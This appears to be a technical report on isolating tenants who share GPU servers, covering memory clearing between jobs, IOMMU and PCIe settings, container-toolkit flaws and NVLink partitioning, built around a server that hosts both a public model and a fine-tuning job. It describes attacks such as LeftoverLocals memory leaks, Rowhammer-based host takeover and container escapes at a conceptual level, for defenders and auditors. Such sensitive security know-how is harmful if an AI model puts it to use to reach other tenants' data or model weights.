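|---|---|---|---|
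| Seven instances of 10 GB | 70 GB | 7/7 | 10 GB of memory |
| Four instances of 20 GB | 80 GB | 4/7 | 3/7 of compute |
| Two instances of 40 GB, each with 3/7 of compute | 80 GB | 6/7 | 1/7 of compute |
| Two instances of 40 GB, one with 4/7 of compute and one with 3/7 | 80 GB | 7/7 | Nothing |

The parameters, or weights, of a 7-billion-parameter model occupy 14 GB at two bytes each. The model fits in a 20 GB instance, with up to 6 GB left for the KV cache and working space.

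Training the same model takes more memory. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. That comes to 112 GB, more than the whole GPU has. With this method, a 40 GB instance could hold at most 2.5 billion parameters, before counting the intermediate results that training stores. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need less memory.

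Large training jobs also need fast links between GPUs. NVIDIA's A100-era comparison lists no NVLink support for virtual GPUs that use MIG, so operators should check what their GPU model supports before planning to spread a job across MIG instances.

These limits rule out MIG for lending part of GPU 3. Half of a B200 would give the fine-tuning job 90 GB of memory towards its 1 TB of weights. The deployed model spans GPUs 0 to 3, and the part of it on GPU 3 might not fit in the other half. According to NVIDIA, switching MIG on or off affects every workload on the GPU, so the company would also have to interrupt service to make the change. MPS could share the GPU without a fixed partition, but then a crash in the fine-tuning job could take down the public service.

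### Other vendors' accelerators

AMD's Instinct GPUs support SR-IOV, a standard that lets one physical device appear to the host as several. Red Hat says this separates tenants' drivers more completely than MIG does, but with higher overhead. AMD's MI300X also has a partitioning mode called CPX, which Gu and colleagues compare to MIG. They had no AMD GPU to test, so their results don't show how well AMD's isolation works.

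For Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, the prudent default is to give each tenant a whole chip. An operator should divide a chip between tenants only if the vendor documents what separates their memory inside it, because a feature that assigns cores to different programs may be intended only for scheduling.

### A whole device per tenant

When each tenant has a whole GPU, tenants don't share GPU caches, memory or firmware. They also don't share the GPU's physical memory chips, where Rowhammer attacks can flip bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. Red Hat recommends whole devices for training and for workloads with strict compliance rules.

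When one tenant has a whole GPU, any capacity the tenant doesn't use sits idle. The GPU can still reach the host over PCIe and other GPUs over the fabric, so both paths need their own limits.

### Handing a GPU from serving to training

A whole GPU can still serve two tenants if they use it at different times. NVIDIA gives the example of a GPU that runs seven MIG instances for inference by day and one large instance for training at night. NVIDIA calls this dynamic reconfiguration, but the operator has to stop the day's jobs first, as Liu and colleagues point out. The handover then has five steps:

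1. The control plane stops sending requests to the GPU and lets the current ones finish.
2. The host ends every serving process that uses the GPU.
3. The driver, or a program that the operator trusts, overwrites whatever data the processes left on the GPU.
4. The operator resets the GPU, checks its firmware and reconnects it to the fabric.
5. The control plane withdraws the serving workload's network permissions and storage credentials, then starts the training job with its own.

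Overwriting has to cover three kinds of memory. Main memory holds the weights and the KV cache. Registers hold the values a compute unit is working on. On-chip scratch memory is a small, fast store inside each compute unit for data a kernel will soon reuse. NVIDIA calls it shared memory, and some other vendors call it local memory.

*CUDA Leaks* (2013) shows the danger of not clearing memory between jobs. In an experiment it reports, one process wrote known values into an NVIDIA GPU's main memory and then released that memory. Because nothing set the memory to zero, a second, independent process recovered all of the values by requesting exactly the amount of memory that the first had released. It recovered only some of them when it requested a different amount.

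*A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) describes similar leaks from registers and scratch memory. When a kernel runs out of registers, it "spills" values into main memory. Clearing only the registers would leave those copies behind, so the survey recommends that drivers clear them as well.

A current data center GPU can write several terabytes per second, so it could overwrite 180 GB of main memory in well under a second. Loading the next model takes tens of seconds or more. Skipping the overwrite therefore saves very little time, even if the GPU switches jobs a hundred times a day.

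### LeftoverLocals

Scratch memory needs to be cleared between programs, as well as main memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) showed in *LeftoverLocals* that GPUs from several vendors left one program's data in scratch memory, where the next program could read it. Data leaked even between separate processes and containers, which were assumed to be isolated from each other. An attacker only had to be able to run ordinary GPU programs on the same machine, without special privileges.

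On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer graphics card, each run of the attacker's kernel recovered about 5.5 MB, which is all of the card's scratch memory (84 compute units with 65,536 bytes each). While a 7-billion-parameter language model answered one query, the leak totaled 181 MB, about 33 times that amount.

This was enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision. The attacker recomputed the output by combining the stolen data with the model's weights, so the attack worked only if the attacker could also obtain those weights. Keeping the weights secret would have prevented this reconstruction, but the model's data would still have leaked.

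The table shows the vendors' varied responses as of early 2024. The information comes from Sorensen and Khlaaf, except for AMD's plan, which comes from ITPro's *GPU memory vulnerability could allow hackers to access LLM responses*.

| Vendor | Position in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| AMD | Affected; planned an optional mode that clears scratch memory between processes |
| Apple | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips; an M2 laptop still leaked |
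| Qualcomm | Firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | Some GPUs affected; fix released in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | Said their devices were not affected |
| Intel | Gave no reply; the two GPUs tested did not leak |

Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that earlier research on NVIDIA's GPUs may partly explain the company's position. AMD said its planned mode would be off by default, so an auditor of a shared AMD cluster should find out whether the mode covers the GPUs in use and whether an administrator has turned it on. The mode also stops processes from running in parallel, so an operator can't combine it with simultaneous sharing.

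Where no fix exists, programmers can make each kernel overwrite its scratch memory with zeros before it ends. This is hard to verify, because a compiler may delete the overwriting instructions if nothing uses the zeros. It also protects only programs whose owners have made the change. A better check is to fill the memory with a known value in one job and search for that value from the next, which is how the researchers found the leak. Operators can run the same test on main memory in every audit.

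### Reset and firmware

A device reset restarts the GPU's internal engines from a known state. It requires every job on the GPU to stop, which is not a problem during a handover. NVIDIA instructs operators who switch MIG off on B200 and B300 servers to make sure its Fabric Manager software is running, so that the links between GPUs restart properly.

Resetting a GPU may not erase its memory, so the operator should overwrite the memory separately unless the vendor documents that the reset clears it. A reset also doesn't clear the host's memory or disks, where the serving software may have put part of the KV cache to save space on the GPU.

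Firmware in a board's permanent storage survives a reset, because the GPU loads it again when it restarts. If a tenant replaced that firmware, every later tenant would get the altered version. Firmware has wide powers. According to Liu and colleagues, much of the software that creates and schedules work on NVIDIA GPUs runs as closed firmware on a processor inside the chip. Operators should therefore block tenants from updating firmware and accept only versions signed by the vendor. They can also check that the installed version is the expected one through attestation, a signed hardware report of what is running.

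On the example server, the morning handover deserves more care than the evening one because it could leak unreleased weights to a workload that strangers can reach from the internet. The evening handover could leak users' prompts to the company's own fine-tuning job.

### Choices for the example server

The most important requirement is that a customer who has taken over the code tool and its operating system can't read the fine-tuning job's memory. Time-slicing, MPS and ordinary MIG can't meet this requirement if both workloads share an operating system and driver, because the attacker could gain control of the driver that writes the page tables. The company should therefore separate the operating systems before considering how to divide GPUs. The choices below assume it has decided to share the server despite failing RAND's SL3.

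| Decision | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code tool | A virtual machine with no GPU | The tool runs on the CPU, so its users need no access to a GPU driver |
| GPUs 0–3 and GPUs 4–7 by day | Whole devices, with one virtual machine and driver for each group | Taking over the serving driver doesn't give control of the fine-tuning job's page tables |
| Part of GPU 3 in quiet periods | Don't lend it | The fine-tuning job would gain little memory, and the public service would risk crashes or interruptions |
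| GPUs 0–3 at night | Lend all four if other servers can take the requests | The job's GPU memory on this server doubles, and the two workloads never use a GPU at the same time |
| Each handover | Clear all GPU memory, reset, check firmware and change credentials | Prompts could leak in the evening and unreleased weights in the morning |
| A small model that screens users' prompts | MPS with memory limits, on a serving GPU with room to spare | The company trusts both programs and can accept that they may crash together |
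| A small model from another customer | A MIG instance in its own virtual machine, on a different server | The customer needs protection from its neighbors' crashes and shouldn't be near unreleased weights |

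## Confining an accelerator's access to the host machine

On the example server, the deployed model and the fine-tuning job each have a virtual machine with four whole GPUs. The CPU's page tables keep the two virtual machines out of each other's memory, but they don't apply to the GPUs, which reach host memory by direct memory access (DMA). Without a separate limit, an attacker who took over the serving virtual machine could use GPU 0 to copy the fine-tuning job's data out of host memory. *VFIO*, the Linux kernel document on giving programs and virtual machines direct access to devices, treats DMA as the most critical part of a device to control.

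### The path of a DMA request

Suppose a program on GPU 0 reads a batch of prompts from host memory.

1. The GPU looks up the program's virtual address in that program's own page table. If the table has no entry, the request never leaves the chip.
2. The GPU sends the request over the PCIe bus, labeled with an ID that identifies the sender.
3. A PCIe switch, which connects several devices to one port on the CPU, passes the request up. The switch can refuse a request with a false ID.
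4. The IOMMU, which sits between the devices and host memory, uses the ID to find a page table for that device. It translates the address again, and refuses the request if the table has no entry or doesn't allow that kind of access.
5. The memory controller fetches the data.

The IOMMU's check matters most. An attacker who has taken over the virtual machine controls the driver, and through it the GPU's page tables, but the hypervisor writes the IOMMU's tables from outside the virtual machine.

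In the kernel documentation's example, a device may read and write 1 MB of memory, starting at what the device sees as address 0. With 4,096-byte pages, that is 256 pages, numbered 0 to 255. If GPU 0 had only this mapping, the IOMMU would handle two read requests as follows (the physical page number is made up).

| Address requested | Page and offset | IOMMU's entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,500 | Page 5, byte 20 | Physical page 3,001 | Permitted: the GPU reads 3,001 × 4,096 + 20 = 12,292,116 |
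| 1,200,000 | Page 292, byte 3,968 | None | Refused: the IOMMU reports a fault to the host |

If the fine-tuning job's data is in physical page 8,000 and no entry in GPU 0's table points to that page, GPU 0 has no address that leads to the data. A request from GPU 4 for the same address, 20,500, would go through a different table and reach different memory.

Devices also send interrupts, signals that make a CPU stop and respond. According to Lenovo Press, the IOMMU can route each device's interrupts to the right virtual machine, a function called interrupt remapping.

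None of this works if the IOMMU is off, which is a common default. Andrew Kwong, who co-wrote a 2026 paper on attacking GPUs, explains in *New Rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running Nvidia GPUs* (2026) that the BIOS, the firmware that starts a server, leaves it off to preserve compatibility and avoid the delay of translating addresses. Hosts that pass GPUs to virtual machines normally need the IOMMU, so the default is most dangerous on hosts that run only containers. Even when on, an IOMMU is ineffective in Linux's "identity" mode, which maps each device address to the physical address with the same number.

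### Traffic that bypasses the IOMMU

A GPU can use PCIe to reach another device's memory as well as the host's. If both devices are below the same switch, the switch may send requests directly between them without the IOMMU checking them. PCIe Access Control Services (ACS) settings make the switch send these requests up towards the CPU first, so that the IOMMU can check them.

Gunthorpe (2025) points out in *Fix incorrect iommu_groups with PCIe ACS* that ACS controls only where a port's outgoing requests can go. Suppose GPUs 3 and 4 share a switch and the operator turns ACS on only for GPU 4's port. GPU 4's requests then go through the IOMMU, but GPU 3 can still reach GPU 4 directly, so the operator has to turn ACS on for both ports.

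Linux puts devices that it can't isolate from one another into the same IOMMU group, and allows each group only one owner. If two GPUs are in the same group, the hypervisor can't safely give them to different virtual machines. But Linux can group devices incorrectly. Gunthorpe, an engineer at NVIDIA, found that Linux put every device behind a switch in its own group even when ACS was off, and called this "a serious failure for the VFIO security model". Gunthorpe's proposed fix merged the affected groups on a test server with five switches.

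A kernel update can also change the groups. In April 2026 an engineer reported in the Linux kernel mailing list's *PCI* thread that an update had cut one system from about 90 groups to about 60. An auditor should therefore check the groups after every kernel update, and also read the settings on the switches.

Operators often turn ACS off to increase speed. NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting* recommends this on bare-metal servers, which run without virtual machines, because sending traffic between devices through the CPU can slow it badly or hang it. On some servers, operators turn ACS off by disabling I/O virtualization in the BIOS, which also removes the IOMMU's protection. AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* also includes a script for turning ACS off. The advice is reasonable for a server with one tenant. But virtual machines need ACS, according to NVIDIA, so a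 server tuned this way for one large training job isn't ready to be divided between tenants until an operator reverses the changes. Linux doesn't change ACS settings after startup, so it won't reverse them while the server is running (Gunthorpe (2026), in *PCI*).

### Virtual devices

When two containers share a GPU, their memory requests normally have the same ID, so the IOMMU applies one table to both. Only the GPU's own page tables then keep one container out of the other's host memory. Some devices can add a process number to each request, which lets the IOMMU use a separate table for each process.

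SR-IOV lets virtual machines share a device without sharing access to host memory. A device that supports it has one physical function, through which the host manages the device, and several virtual functions, each with its own ID. The hypervisor can give each virtual machine one virtual function and its own IOMMU table. Network cards often work this way too.

The IOMMU still depends on the device to put the right ID on each request. It also can't control what happens inside the device, and SR-IOV doesn't guarantee that two virtual functions have separate caches or that the device clears its memory between tenants. Gunthorpe adds that the PCIe standard is confusing about how ACS applies to SR-IOV, and the proposed Linux fix leaves that question open. Buyers should ask the vendor whether virtual functions on the same device can reach each other directly.

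### Devices that cache translations

Looking up every address in the IOMMU takes time, so address translation services (ATS) let a device cache the results. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes the sequence. The device first checks its own cache. If the translation isn't there, it asks the IOMMU, which looks up the physical address and sends it back. The device caches the translation and from then on sends requests that contain the physical address, marked as already translated.

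*iommu/vt-d* (Lu, 2023) says that the IOMMU checks whether a device is allowed to send requests marked as translated, but doesn't check the address. A GPU with malicious firmware could therefore mark a request for physical page 8,000 as translated and read the fine-tuning job's data. A tenant's ordinary program can't do this, because the GPU's hardware controls which requests are marked. With ATS on, the host's safety depends on the device's hardware and firmware, which is another reason to check firmware at every handover.

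Linux does not enable Address Translation Services (ATS) for devices marked as untrusted, but it applies that mark to devices on external ports such as Thunderbolt. It treats a GPU in an internal slot as trusted regardless of who is renting it.

The main reason to turn ATS on is network speed. The fine-tuning job's gradients travel between its GPUs and their network cards, and NVIDIA's *Appendix* on virtual machine settings states that this traffic reaches full speed only with ATS on in the network card. NVIDIA's cards have it off by default. The operator also has to set ACS on the switches to allow marked requests:

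| ACS setting | What it does | NVIDIA's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Source validation | Refuses requests with a false ID | On |
| Request redirection | Sends requests between devices up towards the IOMMU | On |
| Translation blocking | Refuses requests marked as translated | Off |
| Direct translated access | Lets marked requests go straight from one device to another | On |

These settings are a reasonable compromise for the fine-tuning job. Ordinary requests still go through the IOMMU, but getting the extra speed requires trusting the network cards' firmware. The serving virtual machine should leave ATS off on its network cards unless it needs the same speed.

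Some operators have to leave ATS on. Chen (2026), in *Allow ATS to be always on for certain ATS-capable devices*, explains that some NVIDIA GPUs need it even when the IOMMU isn't translating their ordinary requests. Linux's IOMMU maintainer Rödel (2026) accepted Chen's change a week later.

Cached translations can also become out of date. When the host takes a page away from a device, it sends the device a command to discard the old translation. If the device doesn't respond, it may keep writing to a page that now belongs to someone else. *iommu/arm-smmu-v3* (Chen, 2026) warns that this fault can silently corrupt data on Arm servers and proposes quarantining the device. *Disable ATS via iommu during PCI resets* (Chen, 2025) notes that the PCIe standard allows a device to ignore these commands during a reset. At each handover, the host should therefore turn ATS off before it resets the GPU,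 and shouldn't reuse the old tenant's host memory until the reset has finished.

### Containers and virtual machines

Containers share the host's kernel (the core of the operating system) and GPU driver, while a virtual machine that receives a whole GPU runs its own kernel and driver. To hand over the GPU, the host detaches its drivers from every device in the GPU's IOMMU group. The hypervisor then maps only the virtual machine's memory in the IOMMU's table.

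| | Container | Container in gVisor | Virtual machine with a whole GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The host's | A substitute that runs on top of the host's | Its own |
| GPU driver | The host's | The host's, through a filter | Its own |
| Host memory the IOMMU lets the GPU reach | Whatever the host's driver has mapped for any job | The same | Only the virtual machine's |
| If an attacker takes over the driver | The attacker controls the host and every container | The same | The attacker controls one virtual machine |

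The driver is the common point of failure for containers. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's driver controls the GPU's page tables and also runs with the kernel's privileges. Every container that uses a GPU has to send commands to the driver, so any of these containers may be able to exploit a flaw in how the driver handles a command.

The GPU can also attack the driver. It has to write some data into the driver's host memory, so the IOMMU has to permit those writes, and the IOMMU doesn't check what they contain. Lin and colleagues took over a GPU by flipping bits in its memory, then used it to corrupt data that the driver trusted and gained full control of the host with the IOMMU on. If the GPU had been assigned to a virtual machine with its own driver, the corruption would have hit that virtual machine's kernel, and the attacker would have needed another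 flaw to reach the host.

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, adds a layer between a container and the host. It runs a substitute kernel as an ordinary program and handles most of the container's system calls there, so an attacker can reach much less of the host's kernel. GPU programs still need NVIDIA's driver. gVisor forwards only the driver commands on an approved list, which puts rarely used parts of the driver out of reach but doesn't protect against a flaw in an approved command. Two gVisor containers on the same driver would therefore fail RAND's test for independent layers. gVisor is a better fit for the example server's code tool, which needs no GPU. Inside the tool's virtual machine, it would put one more barrier between customers' code and the tool's operating system.

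Some hardware limits the choice of isolation methods. Nazaraliyev and colleagues report that NVIDIA's virtual GPUs aren't available on its Grace Hopper, which joins an Arm CPU to a GPU. The strongest separation they found for tenants sharing that GPU was to give each one a MIG instance in a container, but those containers share a driver.

### Flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to the host's GPUs and driver. It runs with high privileges on the host and processes container images that a tenant may have written. A mistake in the toolkit can therefore let a tenant escape the container even if the GPU and its driver have no flaws.

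| Flaw | What failed | Effect | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | A check during container setup | A malicious image could reach the host's files | Up to 1.16.1, in the default configuration | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A setup program, or hook, that runs with host privileges | Full control of the host | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | A check in the toolkit | An attacker could run code, gain privileges and change data | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

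The 2024 and 2026 flaws are both race conditions, in which an attacker changes something after software checks it but before the software uses it. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) disclosed another in February 2025, CVE-2025-23359, which also affects the default configuration.

The security company Wiz found CVE-2025-23266, which has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* warns that a malicious customer of a shared AI service could have used it to steal or alter other customers' data and models. Wiz had already shown that similar escapes exposed customer data at the hosting companies Replicate and DigitalOcean. Operators who couldn't update immediately to fix CVE-2025-23266 could turn off the faulty hook. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no such workaround for the 2026 flaw, made public on 1 July, so operators have to update.

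Configuration changes were a poor substitute for updates. According to the AI vulnerability database AVID, the 2024 flaw didn't affect operators who used the Container Device Interface (CDI), another way of attaching devices. But in toolkit versions before 1.17.5, the 2025 flaw affected only CDI mode, so an operator who had switched to CDI and put off updating would have been exposed to it.

Wiz concludes that containers shouldn't be the only barrier between tenants and recommends adding a stronger one, such as virtualization. Wiz sells security products, but the toolkit's record supports the advice. The company in the example can still use containers inside each virtual machine. A customer who escaped from a serving container would then control the serving virtual machine and GPUs 0 to 3, but would still have to get past the hypervisor and the IOMMU to reach the fine-tuning job.

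### Settings to check

The company can't check most of these settings from inside its virtual machines, because they belong to the host. It should ask the cloud provider for evidence of the settings and write them into the contract. The settings don't protect the company from the provider's staff, who can change the IOMMU's tables. Protection from the staff requires encrypted transfers between the CPU and the GPU.

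| Setting | What the auditor should find | How it commonly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IOMMU in the BIOS | On | It was off by default, or someone turned it off to speed up transfers between GPUs |
| IOMMU mode in the operating system | Translating addresses for every GPU and network card | Identity mode lets devices use physical addresses unchanged |
| Interrupt remapping | On | An administrator allowed unsafe interrupts to get a device working |
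| VFIO's "no-IOMMU" mode | Off | Someone enabled it for a test and forgot it |
| IOMMU groups | No group contains devices from two tenants | Linux reports separate groups although ACS is off, or a kernel update changes them |
| ACS | Source validation and redirection on at every switch port between tenants | A bare-metal tuning script turned them off, or custom settings disappeared at a reboot |
| ATS | Off unless a device needs it, with signed firmware where it is on | Someone turned it on for speed and nobody checks the firmware |
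| GPU driver | One per tenant, with current security updates | Containers from different tenants share the host's driver |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Version 1.19.1 or later | Old server images bring back a vulnerable version |

NVIDIA's quick check for ACS can mislead an auditor because it tests only whether source validation is on. That is enough to warn an administrator that ACS might be slowing transfers, but source validation can be on while redirection, the setting that sends device-to-device traffic to the IOMMU, is off. The auditor should read each setting separately.

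After the inspection, the provider should run two tests. With no tenants on the server, it can have a device request an address that its IOMMU table doesn't contain, and confirm that the request fails and the host records a fault. It should also try to read one GPU's memory over PCIe from a GPU assigned to the other virtual machine. The provider should repeat both tests after every BIOS update, kernel update or change to the switches.

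## Partitioning the links between accelerators

The IOMMU and the PCIe switch settings don't apply to NVLink, which joins the example server's GPUs through separate wiring. Even if the provider gets every PCIe setting right, GPU 3 in the serving virtual machine may still be able to read GPU 4's memory over NVLink unless something on the NVLink side blocks the request.

### How one GPU reads another's memory

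In a server with eight B200 or B300 GPUs, two switch chips called NVSwitches connect the GPUs to one another. Each GPU has 18 NVLinks, nine to each switch, according to NVIDIA's guide to its fabric software (NVIDIA, 2019), which now covers these servers.

Some NVLink fabrics extend across several servers. Suppose a training job uses GPU A in one server and GPU B in another. NVIDIA describes how A gets access to B's memory:

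1. The program on GPU B sets aside some memory to share. The driver gives that memory a fabric address, which identifies it across the whole fabric, and gives the program a handle that stands for it.
2. The program on GPU B sends the handle to the program on GPU A.
3. GPU A's driver uses the handle to find the fabric address, then maps a virtual address to it.
4. When the program on GPU A reads that virtual address, the GPU's hardware recognizes that the memory belongs to another GPU and sends a request over NVLink.
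5. An NVSwitch looks up the destination in its routing table and forwards the request to GPU B.

An uncompromised driver maps only memory that another program has shared, but an attacker who controls the driver may be able to map any fabric address. The switch's routing table can still block requests to that address, much as the IOMMU does for host memory.

### Fabric Manager

A partition is a set of GPUs that are allowed to reach one another over NVLink. On B200 and B300 servers, two programs set up partitions. Fabric Manager configures the GPUs' side of the links and activates or deactivates partitions at the operator's command. NVLink Subnet Manager, which NVIDIA adapted from its InfiniBand software, writes the switches' routing tables.

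By default, Fabric Manager joins all the GPUs into one fabric. An operator with several tenants has to choose another mode.

| Mode | Who controls the switches | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Bare metal (the default) | The host | One tenant, whose GPUs can all reach one another |
| Full passthrough | The tenant's virtual machine | A tenant who rents all eight GPUs |
| Shared NVSwitch | A separate service virtual machine that the operator trusts | Tenants with one, two, four or eight whole GPUs |
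| Virtual GPU | The host | Tenants with virtual GPUs |

NVIDIA recommends the shared mode. Before starting a tenant's virtual machine, the control plane picks a partition and has Fabric Manager activate it. Activation fails if another active partition is using any of the same GPUs. When the tenant leaves, the hypervisor shuts down the virtual machine, has Fabric Manager deactivate the partition, and resets the GPUs.

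Tenants in this mode can't see the switches, but their GPUs can still send messages to Fabric Manager, the software that controls them. Starting with the H100, GPUs in a tenant's virtual machine set up their links by sending it special packets over NVLink. Because Fabric Manager processes packets from every tenant, a flaw in how it handles them could break the separation for all tenants. Operators should update Fabric Manager as promptly as they update drivers.

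If the service virtual machine crashes, running tenants keep their links, but the operator can't start or stop a partition until the virtual machine is running again. If only Fabric Manager restarts, the hypervisor has 60 seconds to send it a list of the active partitions, and Fabric Manager then allows traffic only within those. An outdated list could cut off a current tenant or leave a departed tenant's routes open.

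Partitions on one server also share the physical switches. For earlier generations, NVIDIA lists switch faults that force every tenant on the server to shut down.

NVIDIA supplies a tool that reads the switches' routing tables and shows how many links connect each pair of GPUs. NVIDIA advises operators to run it whenever they activate or deactivate a partition. The tool doesn't work on B200 and B300 servers, so an auditor of those servers can't use it to confirm that the tables match the partitions Fabric Manager reports.

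### Tests on a B300 server

The best public evidence on these partitions comes from *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), which reports tests on an eight-GPU B300 server using confidential virtual machines, whose memory the host can't read. Yin and Wang work for Phala, a confidential computing company, and the server's maker, Supermicro, gave them temporary access to it. Their B300 results are from single runs, and they have since returned the server.

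Fabric Manager offered 15 partitions: one with eight GPUs, two with four each, four with two each, and eight with one each. Activating or deactivating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds per tenant, which is short compared with loading a large model.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| One tenant with two GPUs | Each GPU could reach the other, and copies between them ran at 510 GB/s |
| Two tenants at once, two GPUs each | Each tenant saw only its own two GPUs |
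| Two tenants at once, four GPUs each | Both started and reported healthy links, but a software problem prevented GPU programs from running |
| One tenant with eight GPUs | A Fabric Manager bug prevented the workload tests |

NVLink's rated speed on these GPUs is 900 GB/s in each direction, so the copies reached a little over half of it. Yin and Wang didn't repeat the measurement with confidential mode off, so it isn't clear whether encryption caused any of the shortfall.

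The tests show that the partitions work for cooperative tenants. A tenant who sees only two GPUs in a device list might still be able to reach a third with a modified driver, and Yin and Wang don't report trying this. The example server needs to support two tenants with four GPUs each, and there is even less evidence for that layout because no GPU program ran on it. The provider should test that layout itself, and try to cross the boundary, before it accepts confidential work.

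### What a tenant can't verify

A tenant on the B300 server can get signed evidence about its virtual machine and its GPUs. It can also see which GPUs it has and whether their links are healthy. But it can't verify which version of Fabric Manager set up its partition, how the operator configured that software, or what the switches' routing tables contain. The host controls all three, so the tenant has to trust the host.

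This matters for the requirement that the cloud provider's staff can't read the fine-tuning job's weights. Someone who controls the host could change the routes and put GPUs 3 and 4 in the same partition. NVIDIA offers NVLink encryption on B200 and B300 servers, and Yin and Wang's tenants had it turned on, so misrouting a packet shouldn't by itself expose its contents. But the tenant can't tell from link encryption who else can send requests to its GPUs.

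NVIDIA's previous generation, Hopper, avoids the problem by not sharing the switches. In its protected mode for multiple GPUs, one virtual machine gets all eight GPUs and all four switches (NVIDIA (2025)). The tenant can then check the switches and the layout of the links as well as the GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*. But Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic, and a tenant who needs four GPUs has to rent eight.

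Some newer software has the same restriction. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* requires operators of its Confidential Containers to give every GPU and switch on a server to one virtual machine. A provider that uses Confidential Containers can't divide the example server between two confidential tenants, even though the hardware has suitable partitions.

To close this gap, Yin and Wang suggest, among other measures, that the operator run Fabric Manager in a service virtual machine that supports attestation, so that tenants could check which software controls the switches. They also propose signing the routing state, because attestation wouldn't show what the software had written to the switches. A tenant could then compare the signed routes with the partition it had rented. This would help against a dishonest host only if the host couldn't access the signing key.

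For the longer term, they propose attesting device connections in the style of TDISP. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes TDISP as a protocol that extends a confidential virtual machine's protected environment to a PCIe device, such as a GPU. Both the CPU and the device must support it. TDISP is for PCIe, so NVLink switches would need an equivalent protocol.

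NVIDIA's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts the whole NVLink fabric, according to VentureBeat. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* calls the result a unified security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Encryption alone doesn't let tenants verify the routing tables, so buyers who plan to put several tenants in one rack should ask whether each tenant can do so. Until a vendor can show that tenants can verify them, a company that doesn't trust its provider's staff should rent whole servers for its most sensitive jobs.

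### Racks that share one fabric

In NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, Fabric Manager and the subnet manager run in the switches' own operating system (NVIDIA). An attacker who takes over a server therefore doesn't automatically control the routes, but the switches' administrator accounts need protection.

All 72 GPUs start in one default partition and can communicate with each other. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* shows how to split the rack in two. The administrator deletes the default partition, creates two empty ones, and assigns 36 GPUs to each. The servers keep reporting the old partition numbers until the administrator resets the GPUs or reboots. Changing partitions disrupts running jobs, so NVIDIA advises doing it in a maintenance window. This makes repartitioning poorly suited to lending GPUs back and forth every night.

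According to NVIDIA, GPUs in different partitions have no NVLink path between them. Their servers can still reach each other over other networks or through shared storage.

Within a partition, a background service called IMEX arranges memory sharing between servers. It sends the information required for step 3 above over the ordinary network, while the reads and writes go over NVLink. The servers an operator configures to share memory this way form an IMEX domain. A program also needs permission to use an IMEX channel, which appears on the server as a device file.

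An IMEX domain is safest when it covers only one job. NVIDIA's job management software runs the IMEX service only on the job's servers, and NVIDIA warns that jobs become fragile if the service is left running more widely. Kubernetes' *ComputeDomains* creates a separate set of IMEX services for each workload by default. On Amazon's rack-scale machines, a script can configure IMEX at the start of each job with the addresses of that job's servers (AWS's *Configure UltraServer instances*).

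A public service and a workload that uses unreleased weights need separate NVLink partitions or separate racks. NVIDIA says that the scheduler and IMEX domains often provide enough isolation without separate partitions, which is reasonable for jobs from one team. But IMEX runs in each server's operating system, so an attacker who takes over the operating system also controls IMEX.

### TPU slices

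Google's TPU chips connect directly to their neighbors instead of through a central switch like NVSwitch, and they forward traffic for one another. Google divides a pod, a large group of connected chips, into slices and gives each job a slice.

TPU v4 systems are built from cubes of 64 chips, four along each edge. Fixed electrical links connect the chips inside a cube, and optical switches connect the cubes. These switches use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fiber to another, so two cubes can exchange traffic over the optical links only if the control plane has set up a light path between them. A slice made of whole cubes therefore has a physical boundary, although the tenant must trust Google to set the mirrors correctly.

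A slice smaller than a cube lacks that boundary, because fixed links connect its chips to those in the neighboring slice. A customer with a sensitive job should either ask Google what disables those links before running it next to another tenant's job, or rent the whole cube.

Larger slices have to be made of whole cubes, so a job that needs 80 chips takes two cubes, or 128 chips. The other 48 are stranded, meaning that the job doesn't need them but nobody else can use them.

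### Allocating the example server

NVIDIA lists the same 15 partitions for B200 and B300 servers. The next table shows how many GPUs a job strands if all its GPUs need to communicate over NVLink.

| GPUs the job needs | Smallest partition | GPUs stranded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |

A six-GPU job could instead use a partition of four and a partition of two, but the two groups would have to communicate over a slower path. Operators can replace the default partitions with their own. NVIDIA's example of custom partitions groups different GPUs together but keeps the same four partition sizes.

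Placement can leave free GPUs unusable for a larger job, even when every job's size matches a partition size. The default partitions of four are positions 1–4 and 5–8, numbered in physical order. If the scheduler puts one-GPU jobs in positions 1 and 5, six GPUs are free but neither partition of four is fully available. Putting the jobs in positions 1 and 2 would keep 5–8 available.

The scheduler therefore has to track partitions as well as free GPUs. VMware's software detects the links and matches each virtual machine to GPUs with the connections it needs (Denneman, 2026, *Topology-Aware Multi-GPU VM Placement*). Kubernetes can also use Fabric Manager partitions when it assigns whole GPUs to virtual machines (Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough*). With other software, the provider may have to write its own program to control Fabric Manager. According to NVIDIA's *Known Limitations*,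 this is necessary to split a server into two virtual machines with four GPUs each, as in the example server.

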